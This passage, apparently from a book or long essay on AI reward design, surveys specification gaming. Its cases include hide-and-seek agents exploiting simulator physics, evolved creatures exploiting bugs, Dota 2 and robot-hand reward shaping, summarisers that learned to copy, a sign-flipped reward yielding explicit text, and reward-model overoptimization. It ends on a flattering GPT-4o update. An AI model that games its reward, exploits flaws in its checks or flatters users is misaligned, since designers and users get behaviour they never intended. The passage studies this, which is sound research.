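The exploits might never have appeared in a simpler experiment. When the researchers removed the walls but kept everything else random, training reached only four stages. With no walls and one agent per team, it reached only two, and the hiders just ran away or carried boxes as shields. The standard setup used batches of 64,000 short sequences for each training update, and runs with batches of 16,000 or fewer never reached even ramp defense. A team with less computing power could have used the same simulator, seen only sensible behavior, and concluded that the physics was fine.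 This fits Krakovna and colleagues' point that stronger algorithms find flaws that weaker ones miss.

### How a seeker surfs

The paper describes one game in which a seeker surfs on a box. During the preparation phase, a single hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. Once the seeker can move, it grabs a square box and drags it next to one of the locked ramps. It climbs the ramp, jumps onto the box, rides the box to the edge of the fort and jumps inside.

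Using a locked ramp to get onto a box is ordinary good play. The seeker needs the ramp because the boxes are too high to get onto from the floor, and although a locked ramp can't move, seekers can still climb it. The seeker exploits a flaw in the simulator only when it rides the box.

A person who stands on a crate and pulls on its front edge can't slide it steadily across a floor, because the feet push the crate backward as hard as the hands pull it forward. OpenAI's agents have no feet. Their movement action simply applies a force to the agent's own body, with nothing pushed in the opposite direction. On the floor this is a harmless shortcut that saves the designers from having to simulate legs or wheels. But the action works just as well when the agent isn't on the ground. If an agent on top of a box grabs the box, the two are bound together, and pushing the agent pushes the box as well.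 With a push of F, friction of f between the box and the floor, and masses of m for the agent and M for the box, both accelerate at

a = (F − f) / (m + M)

whenever F is larger than f. For the person on the crate, the forward and backward forces cancel, so F is effectively zero and the crate stays where it is.

None of the rules looks dangerous by itself. The designers would have had to consider the movement force, the grab and the height of a box together to predict box surfing. A programmer could fix the flaw without changing the reward by applying an equal and opposite push to whatever the agent is standing on, so that the box stops moving.

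The hiders responded by learning to lock all the boxes during the preparation phase. This defense only partly worked, and their reward kept falling even after they discovered it. The researchers think that one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two and three locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes, respectively, than a single hider did.

The surfing was also hard to detect from the reward. In a competitive game, a team's score can fall because the team got worse or its opponents got better, and the researchers warn that reward alone can't distinguish the two. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, but surfing showed up there only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase, so identifying it required watching the seekers play.

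### Fleeing hiders and flying seekers

In the "Surprising behaviors" section of its announcement, OpenAI warns that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. Short videos show three exploits besides box surfing. Packt Hub, a technology news site, summarized the videos' captions at the time.

When the researchers gave no explicit penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases ran away endlessly with a box, according to the caption. They used the boxes as shields, according to the paper. As long as the box blocked the seekers' view, running away earned as much as sitting in a perfect shelter, up to 144 points per game.

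Hiders also removed ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. This had the same purpose as locking the ramps at the edge, but it left the seekers no ramp to climb.

Seekers learned that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Tech Monitor (2019) reproduces a September 17 tweet in which OpenAI described the same trick, and adds that it let the seekers see their opponents from above.

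Each of these descriptions is about a sentence long, and none explains what went wrong in the contact physics or gives the number of runs in which the ramp tricks appeared. The paper covers surfing in much more detail, including when it emerged, how it works and how the other team responded.

The running hiders are the only case here caused mainly by a misspecified reward. Nothing was wrong with the physics. The designers wanted hiders to hide within the arena, but without the penalty, the reward function rewards them for being out of sight anywhere. A person watching a hider disappear into the distance with its box would probably have marked it down, so human feedback might well have worked. But adding the −10 penalty to the written reward was enough to keep agents in "a reasonable space", in the paper's words, and took far less effort than collecting human comparisons.

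Designers can sometimes also deal with a physics flaw by changing the reward. In a simpler version of the game with fixed interior walls, agents also lost points for taking an object out of the arena. The paper doesn't present this as a response to the vanishing ramps, but such a penalty would discourage that trick even if the contact physics weren't fixed.

### Older exploits of simulated physics

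The hide-and-seek researchers cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of similar cases from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make many slightly different copies of a program or virtual creature, score each with a fitness function, and breed from the best. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward function. The organizers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Like Krakovna and colleagues' list, the collection can't show how often such cases occur.

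Several of the stories closely resemble the hide-and-seek exploits. In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures that could swim and jump. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors added up when something moved fast, so some creatures swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. Others knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Very small creatures sank into the floor between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out. This gave them extra energy, which they used to vibrate across the ground.

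The closest precedent comes from NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots, for example by putting walls in their way. During development, the robots learned a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls as intended.

Lehman and colleagues sort their stories into four groups: misspecified fitness functions; "unintended debugging", in which evolution finds a bug in software or hardware; legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected; and similarities to biology. One legitimate solution came from a search for ways a six-legged robot could walk if its legs were damaged. The search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including one in which no foot ever did. The researchers thought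 walking that way was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Like the elbow walk, box surfing is a clever answer to a problem the researchers thought they had closed off. But a real robot with elbows of the same shape could walk on them, while no real robot could ride a box the way the seekers do, so in that respect surfing belongs with the wall-climbing wiggle and the twitching swimmers.

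The collection also shows that some exploits are harder to fix than others. Sims, Cheney and the NERO team patched their simulators and then got realistic movement. William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a physics model supplied by his collaborators. The algorithm put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists patched the model, the algorithm found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. Charles Ofria measured each mutant digital organism in a separate test environment so that he could remove any that copied itself faster than its parent. The survivors stopped copying themselves when they received the test's fixed inputs. He randomized the inputs, but then organisms evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing.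 He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment.

Lehman and colleagues advise experimenters to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to watch their simulated solutions regularly, because high scores can be misleading. In one experiment, creatures bred for jumping seemed to have improved almost tenfold, until the experimenter looked at them and saw that they were tall poles turning somersaults. This use of human judgment differs from the reward model that OpenAI and DeepMind had introduced two years before hide-and-seek, because the person inspects the result and repairs the fitness function or the simulator, and the algorithm goes on optimizing a written rule.

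### Would a human judge have stopped the surfing?

Box surfing is an environment exploit under the distinction drawn at the start. Seekers are rewarded for seeing hiders, and a seeker that surfs into the shelter sees them. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, it pursues the intended goal, but by a method that only faulty physics allows.

A person comparing clips would have had little reason to object to surfing, because a seeker gliding over a wall toward the hiders looks like better play than a seeker stuck outside. The people who built the game seem to have enjoyed it. Bowen Baker, one of the project's leaders, told Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did." The magazine described surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. If people with this attitude had judged the clips, a reward model trained on their choices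 would probably have rewarded surfing, perhaps more highly than the written reward did.

Researchers could have told judges to prefer only moves that are possible in the real world. But they would have needed to suspect the flaw already, and then it would be easier to fix the simulator or subtract points whenever an agent grips the box it is standing on. Nobody has run this experiment, so we can only guess what judges would choose.

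Surfing can reasonably be called a failure of specification as well. The researchers wanted skills that are "physically grounded and human-relevant", and a skill that depends on a force with no physical source is neither. The paper counts surfing as one of six emergent strategies in its main results, but its discussion lists surfing first among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. That description is hard to reconcile with the count of six, because surf defense exists only in response to surfing, so two of the six strategies depend on the flaw. Without them, the experiment still shows a sequence of four strategies, including shelters and ramps. That is a respectable result, but the researchers had more or less expected it.

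### Competition instead of instructions

The paper opens by objecting, much as the human-preferences paper does, that writing reward functions or collecting demonstrations can be "time consuming and costly". It adds that an agent trained alone on a fixed task has little room to improve once it has solved it. It proposes competition between two teams with opposite goals. In a rich enough environment, each team's progress gives the other something new to learn, and nobody has to write a reward for building a shelter or moving a ramp.

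After listing the exploits, the paper calls for research on methods to generate environments without them, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Lehman and colleagues. This fits its approach, because the reward depends only on who sees whom. The environment therefore determines nearly everything else the agents learn, including how to use mistakes in the physics. The paper doesn't propose learning rewards from human judgments, and its reference list doesn't include the human-preferences paper.

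The researchers compared competition with another method that avoids task rewards, which gives an agent a larger bonus for reaching situations it has been in less often. The bonus was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits. This worked acceptably when the program counted only the positions of boxes, since the agent then had to move boxes to earn anything. When it counted everything an agent can observe, the agents moved the boxes much less, because almost any change was new. Unlike competition, this method requires someone to choose what to count.

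But competition gives designers less control over what the agents learn. In one variant, three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers. Each pellet a seeker collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Like the boat in the lagoon, the hiders earned their reward without breaking the game's physics, but not in the way the designers had intended. This time, though, the researchers were delighted, and reported the trap as further evidence that competition leads to complex behavior.

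The evidence is weaker for someone who wants a particular skill. The researchers took agents that had learned hide-and-seek and trained them further on five tests, each with its own target. For the four tests that used reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote rewards by hand, such as 5 points for locking a box plus half the reduction in the agent's distance from it. In three of the five tests, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents that started from scratch and agents first trained on the novelty bonus. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better. The researchers suspect that the agents' building skill was too entangled with the rest of the game to be reused.

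Outside experts raised related doubts with Quanta Magazine. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss firm Nnaisense did not consider the work's methods groundbreaking, given what self-play had already achieved in commercial video games. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such projects aim to fit agents to one niche or to enable them to handle new situations.

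## Dota 2 and the robot hand: written rewards that worked

In 2018 and 2019 OpenAI also ran two projects in which written rewards produced roughly the behavior their designers wanted. OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, learned the computer game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Dactyl, which controls a human-like robot hand, learned in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation and then did it on a physical robot. Both learned with PPO and the same training software.

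### The reward list for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps keep walking toward the enemy base, and heroes earn gold by killing them. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps.

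Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe their goal as maximizing the probability of beating professional players. But a reward for winning arrives only after thousands of actions, and the algorithm then has to work out which of them helped. So team members who knew the game wrote a longer list of rewards at the start of the project, and the team later made only small changes to it. The final list was:

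| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a share of its maximum | 5 | Every hero |
| Barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Towers, by tier from 1 to 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Every hero |
| Unlocking "megas", a stronger type of creep | 4 | Every hero |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Every hero |
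| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | The hero involved |
| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | The hero involved |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | The hero involved |
| Change in health or mana (magical energy), as a share of the maximum | 2 or 0.75 | The hero involved |
| Denying an enemy a creep by killing it first | 0.15 | The hero involved |
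| Dying | −1 | The hero involved |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero involved |
| Last hit, the blow that kills a creep | −0.16 | The hero involved |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero involved |

The designers subtracted a little for kills and last hits to keep the total in proportion, because both also bring gold and experience, which the list already rewards heavily. A last hit still earns about 0.4 points after the penalty.

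Creeps are like the targets in the boat's lagoon, because new ones keep arriving and each is worth points. Heroes also keep the reward for gold after they spend or lose it, so a hero can return to the same situation with more reward than before. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the reward list is loosely modeled on potential-based shaping, but that the theory's guarantees do not apply. The designers therefore needed other ways to keep the agents from farming gold forever.

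### Subtraction, time scaling and team spirit

The training software subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. OpenAI (2018) explained that this keeps agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain at once.

Suppose both teams stop fighting and every hero collects 400 gold a minute. Each hero would earn 400 × 0.006 = 2.4 points a minute without the subtraction, but 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 with it. If one team then destroys an outer tower, each of its heroes gains 2.25 points and each opposing hero loses 2.25.

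Heroes also become much stronger during a game, so most of the points would come near the end and training would neglect the opening. To prevent this, the software multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. After 45 minutes, the factor is about 0.1. The scaling probably also makes stalling less attractive. A thousand gold is worth 6 points to a hero at the start of the game but only 0.6 after 45 minutes, while a win is still worth 5.

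A setting called team spirit, written τ, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 points and each teammate receives 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2. A low τ makes it easier for each hero to learn which of its own actions earned points, but gives it less reason to help its teammates. The researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training.

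### Training on wins and losses alone

In August 2017, OpenAI presented an agent that played one-on-one Dota 2. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) expected the agent to have a shaped reward and wrote that using only wins and losses "barely kisses the realm of possibility".

OpenAI later tried this in the one-on-one game. An agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly than usual. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results, compared with 90 for the best agent trained on the shaped reward. OpenAI considered 70 to be semi-professional level.

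Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale with full teams. They used a separate rating scale, on which random play scores 0 and a program with hand-written rules scores about 100. The agent trained on results alone reached 155. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. The version that beat the world champions scored 254, but it had trained for far longer, so the gap does not measure the value of the reward list.

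The reward list made learning much faster, but the agents could learn to play from the final result alone. The list was also an imperfect proxy for winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original. Both agents earned about the same shaped reward, which the researchers believe is why training had not found the improvement. They could notice the higher win rate because they tracked wins separately from the reward.

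### OpenAI Five against people

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether people could find a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 percent excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

The agents supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, nobody could use items that let a player control several units at once, and the agents relied on hand-written rules to buy equipment. These restrictions limit what we can conclude from the result about skill in the full game. They matter less for judging the reward, since thousands of people tried to beat the agents under the same rules and nearly all failed.

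### Bad habits and bugs

The agents did develop habits the designers disliked. At one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay together on one of the map's three main paths, or lanes, and fight anyone they met. This helped in the short term but gave up the resources on the other lanes. The designers responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes and penalizing it for leaving them, which is the last row of the reward list. A later comparison showed that the penalty had made little difference.

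Early in training, the heroes also learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful creature that guards valuable items, and they kept avoiding it even after they were strong enough to beat it. The designers addressed this by changing the environment rather than the reward. They randomized Roshan's health, so the heroes sometimes met a weak Roshan and learned that fighting it could be worthwhile.

When the researchers trained a second agent in the final version of the environment, its reward and rating fell after it began using an item called the Divine Rapier. The item falls to the ground when its owner dies, and enemies can pick it up. The researchers suspect that it made rewards too erratic for the network to predict. When they repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept improving.

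In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the code behind its Dota 2 wins over amateurs had contained a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. In *jsevillamol's shortform*, a forum writer cited the success of this "seriously buggy" reward as evidence against the view that optimization always amplifies small mistakes in a goal.

The case shows that an error in a written reward doesn't always ruin training. But heroes gain levels gradually, so the bug probably affected only the later part of some games. A mistaken bonus that heroes could collect repeatedly would have been a harder test, because they could have pursued it instead of winning.

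### One line of reward for a robot hand

Dactyl's task had a much shorter reward. The robot is a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial model with five fingers. A block starts on its palm, and the software specifies a target orientation. When the block comes within 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, of the target, the software chooses a new one. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, give the reward at each step as

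r = d_before − d_after

where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. The hand also gains 5 points for reaching a target and loses 20 for dropping the block.

If the block starts 1.5 radians from the target and the hand brings it to 0.4, the angle rewards add up to 1.1, whatever route the block takes. The 5-point bonus brings the total to 6.1, so the penalty for one drop is larger than the reward for three such targets. Turning the block back and forth earns nothing, as with potential-based shaping. The hand can earn the bonus many times, as the boat did with its targets, but only by turning the block to a new orientation each time, which is what the designers wanted.

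The reward doesn't specify a grip. The hand learned several grips that people use, but it often pinched objects with its little finger, probably because that finger has an extra joint and is more flexible. A reward for copying human grips might have discouraged the little-finger pinch.

### Randomizing the simulator

The greater risk was in the simulated physics. The simulator treated the hand's rubber fingertips as rigid and moved the joints directly instead of through tendons. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Sim-to-real transfer of robotic control with dynamics randomization* (2017), warned that behavior learned in simulation is often specific to the simulator. The review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* uses hide-and-seek as its example of agents exploiting a physics engine, and calls such exploitation "highly undesirable" in work meant for real robots.

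Andrychowicz and colleagues could not correct every error in the simulator, so they varied it. At the start of each episode, the software multiplied masses by a random factor from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by one from 0.7 to 1.3. It also changed gravity slightly and delayed the commands to about half the motors. During the episode, it added noise to the measurements and sometimes pushed the block.

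An invented example shows why this discourages exploits. Suppose a trick earns 10 points if friction is within 2 percent of its standard value, but otherwise makes the hand drop the block and lose 20. In a simulator with standard friction, the trick always earns 10. If the friction factor varies evenly between 0.7 and 1.3, the trick works in only one episode out of 15, and its average reward is

(1/15) × 10 − (14/15) × 20 = −18

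A firm grip that earns 5 points in every episode is worse than the trick in the fixed simulator but much better in the varied one.

The policy network also had a memory, so it could adapt its movements to the block it was holding. In 80 percent of cases, five seconds of handling was enough for the researchers to tell from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

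They then trained policies with parts of the randomization removed and tested each policy ten times on the physical hand:

| Training simulator | Median number of targets reached in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No measurement noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No delays, random pushes or other added effects | 2 |
| No randomizations | 0 |

All five policies had the same reward, so the simulator accounts for the differences. The improvement required about 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3, although the computers generated it in 50 hours. Even with all randomizations, a large gap remained between simulation and the physical hand. The policy reached a median of 50 targets, the maximum, in simulation, but individual trials on the physical hand ranged from 1 to 50.

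Randomization cannot remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. The hand managed only a few rotations with a sphere, perhaps because the researchers had not varied anything related to rolling. Randomizing friction and masses would not have fixed box surfing in hide-and-seek either, because every version would still have lacked the backward push on the box.

Andrychowicz and colleagues report no case of the hand cheating its reward. The hand's most common failure was dropping the block while tilting its wrist down. When they locked that joint and continued training, the median on the physical hand rose to 28.5. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports that one engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues with the same policy because his faster laptop hid a timing bug. Everyone's results improved once the team fixed it.

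Later robot projects kept using randomization. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube*, from October 2019, reports a hand that solved the puzzle 60 percent of the time, but only 20 percent from the hardest starting positions. *DexMani* (2026) still uses randomization to train robot hands in simulation, with no further training on the real robot.

### What the boat race lacked

In both projects, a program could detect the final outcome, such as an ancient falling or a block reaching its target, and the reward included points for it. Finishing a boat race is just as clear an outcome, but the boat's only reward was the game's score.

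Dota 2 also has opponents who punish useless behavior. While one team collects gold, the other can destroy the first team's ancient and end the game. CoastRunners has other boats, but Clark and Amodei's account doesn't suggest that those boats could take points from the circling boat or stop it from scoring. The robot hand had no opponents, but it lost points for dropping the block, and tests on the physical robot revealed policies that worked only in simulation.

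Opponents give less protection than this suggests if they learn from the same faulty reward. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions, so both teams could have learned bad play from a serious mistake in the reward list. Matches against people were a more independent test, because the human players were trying to win regardless of what the list rewarded. Opponents also do little to stop agents from exploiting faulty physics, as the surfing seekers showed.

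Finally, engineers watched the agents and kept revising the systems. Over ten months, Berner and colleagues changed the game environment or the network more than twenty times without restarting training. Clark and Amodei also watched their agent, but they published the failure and described no attempt to repair the reward. A written reward did later work in the gridworld version of the race.

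## Language models: rewards from human judgments and from written tests

A program can detect who won a game of Dota 2 or whether Dactyl has turned its block correctly. It can also count the words in a summary of a newspaper article, or check how many of them occur in a summary that a person wrote, but only a reader can judge whether the summary is good. In September 2019, two days after the hide-and-seek paper, OpenAI announced that it had applied the method it used for the backflip, learning rewards from human judgments, to text.

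Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were interested in tasks where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". To support this, they cite research on ROUGE, not the boat or any other game exploit. ROUGE is a standard formula that scores a summary by the words it shares with one written by a person, and the research concluded that training a model to raise its ROUGE score can make its summaries worse.

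### From robot movements to words

The policy was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters. A language model calculates how likely each next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. The policy chooses tokens instead of moving joints, and a finished text is an episode. The reward model started from the same network and gave each text a single score. Labelers from the company Scale AI saw four candidate texts at a time and picked the best one. A four-way version of the comparison formula turned their choices into rewards, and PPO trained the policy.

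In two of the four tasks, the model wrote a 24-token continuation of a passage from a book. Labelers chose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. About 5,000 comparisons per task were enough for labelers to prefer the trained model to the original in 88 percent of cases for happiness and 86 percent for description.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried an automatic reward for happiness, using a neural network trained to distinguish positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human feedback over the one trained on this automatic reward in 77 percent of cases. The review classifier was a weak baseline, since a happy scene in a novel has little in common with a five-star review. Still, the experiment measured how the two kinds of reward compared, which the backflip experiment did not.

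### A penalty for drifting

A reward model trained on ordinary text scores strange text unreliably, and PPO can find strange text that gets high scores. In one test, the review classifier judged the text and the researchers removed their safeguard against this problem. One continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

The safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

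R = r − β ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the trained policy writes it, ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 1,000 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69 with β = 0.1, the value the researchers used for news articles. A penalty of this size matters because they had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1.

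The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π / ρ) over the texts the policy writes. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has drifted from ρ.

Labelers judged only the style of the continuations, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period in roughly the right place. The total reward therefore combined human judgments with rules the researchers wrote.

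### The summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. For each, the researchers collected 60,000 comparisons while the policy trained. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles, though it did skip useless openings such as greetings. Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to the trained model's output for 55 percent of Reddit posts and 60 percent of news articles.

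One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labelers to reject summaries that added information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. When they checked 30 summaries for each of the two datasets, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. This does not explain why labelers also preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copied sentences, since that is much faster than checking a paraphrase against the article.

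The copying model's case is closer to the boat's than to the simulated gripper's. Its summaries were usually accurate, so unlike the gripper, it did not fool its evaluators. The researchers wanted summaries in new words but had not asked for them. Here the incomplete specification was a page of instructions to labelers instead of a game's score.

The labels were also noisy. In a later check of the Reddit task, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61 percent of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Continuing to collect feedback during training had stopped the endless volleys in Pong, but it made poor labeling harder to catch in time. The reward model might already have learned from a careless labeler's answers before anyone identified that person.

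### The flipped sign

During work on happy continuations, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while training pushed it toward the texts that labelers liked least.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

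The labelers and the reward model had both worked as intended. A reward model that more accurately captured what people disliked meant that the faulty program could produce it more reliably. Labelers could only rank four offensive texts, so they had no way to report that something had gone wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every labeler a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

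### Better labels

A year later, much of the same team returned to Reddit posts with larger models and more careful labeling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected the comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers now chose between two summaries, so random choice would give 50 percent agreement. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

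The team gathered 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, using PPO and the same kind of KL penalty. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate reference summaries.

Some of the improvement came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references about 65 percent of the time. The reward model was also biased toward long summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76 percent of the time.

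Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE. In best-of-n, a program generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. As n increased, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE scores than with reward model scores. ROUGE scores matched labelers' judgments 57 percent of the time on summaries from the imitating model, but only about 50 percent of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

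This is stronger support for learned rewards than any of the game exploits, because the researchers applied both kinds of score to the same task and had people judge the results. But it applies to summaries, where the available formula only counts matching words. Achieving the advantage also took thousands of hours of labeling, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

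### More training, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model. They trained a series of policies on an earlier version of the reward model, varying only the strength of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty lets a policy move further from its starting model to get a higher score. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

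The summaries improved at first. With more optimization they got worse, although the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The most heavily optimized policy wrote summaries that conveyed the rough gist of a post, but in odd, misspelled English. Its summary of a Reddit user's complaint that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts were similar, with the same "stubbornly", three question marks and misspelled plea for help at the end.

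This is overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. It also occurs with written proxies, as Stiennon and colleagues found when they optimized ROUGE.

### The overoptimization curve

Measuring this decline precisely with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its judgments as the truth. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these judgments, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

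For reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score followed the curve

R = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient a describes the early improvement and b the later decline. The starting policy has a score of zero.

Take invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.4. A policy that has drifted by 100 nats has d = 10, so its gold score is

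10 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.303) = 0.79

The best score on this curve is about 1.79, at a drift of only 20 nats. The policy has therefore lost more than half of its gain, even though its score from the smaller reward model may still be rising. Beyond about 148 nats, the gold score falls below zero, so the policy would have scored higher without any training.

For best-of-n, the formula is d × (a − bd), with different coefficients. Gao and colleagues chose it using data for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

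The rise and fall appear clearly only in averages over many questions. For example, a language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also gave it a high score. Out of 100, the small reward model's top answer was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored low. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge.

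Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did hardly better than chance. A stronger KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift, so designers would still have to know where to stop.

Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If designers split the drift into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the predicted score rises by b × d × ln k. In the invented example, using two stages raises the predicted score at 100 nats from 0.79 to 3.56. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same after each update and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. It agrees with the results in Pong and in Atari games with frozen reward models.

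The gold model doesn't make the mistakes that human judges make when they get tired, take shortcuts or fall for an illusion. The curve therefore measures the gap between a reward model and the judgments it learned from, but not the gap between those judgments and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work and give OpenAI's simulated gripper as an example of the second gap.

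Later methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as Frye and Feige had done in their gridworld. These methods are also prone to overoptimization, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits them well, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

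By 2025, OpenAI was training the models in ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the signals have to cover, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Designers weight each signal, and the weights shape the model's behavior.

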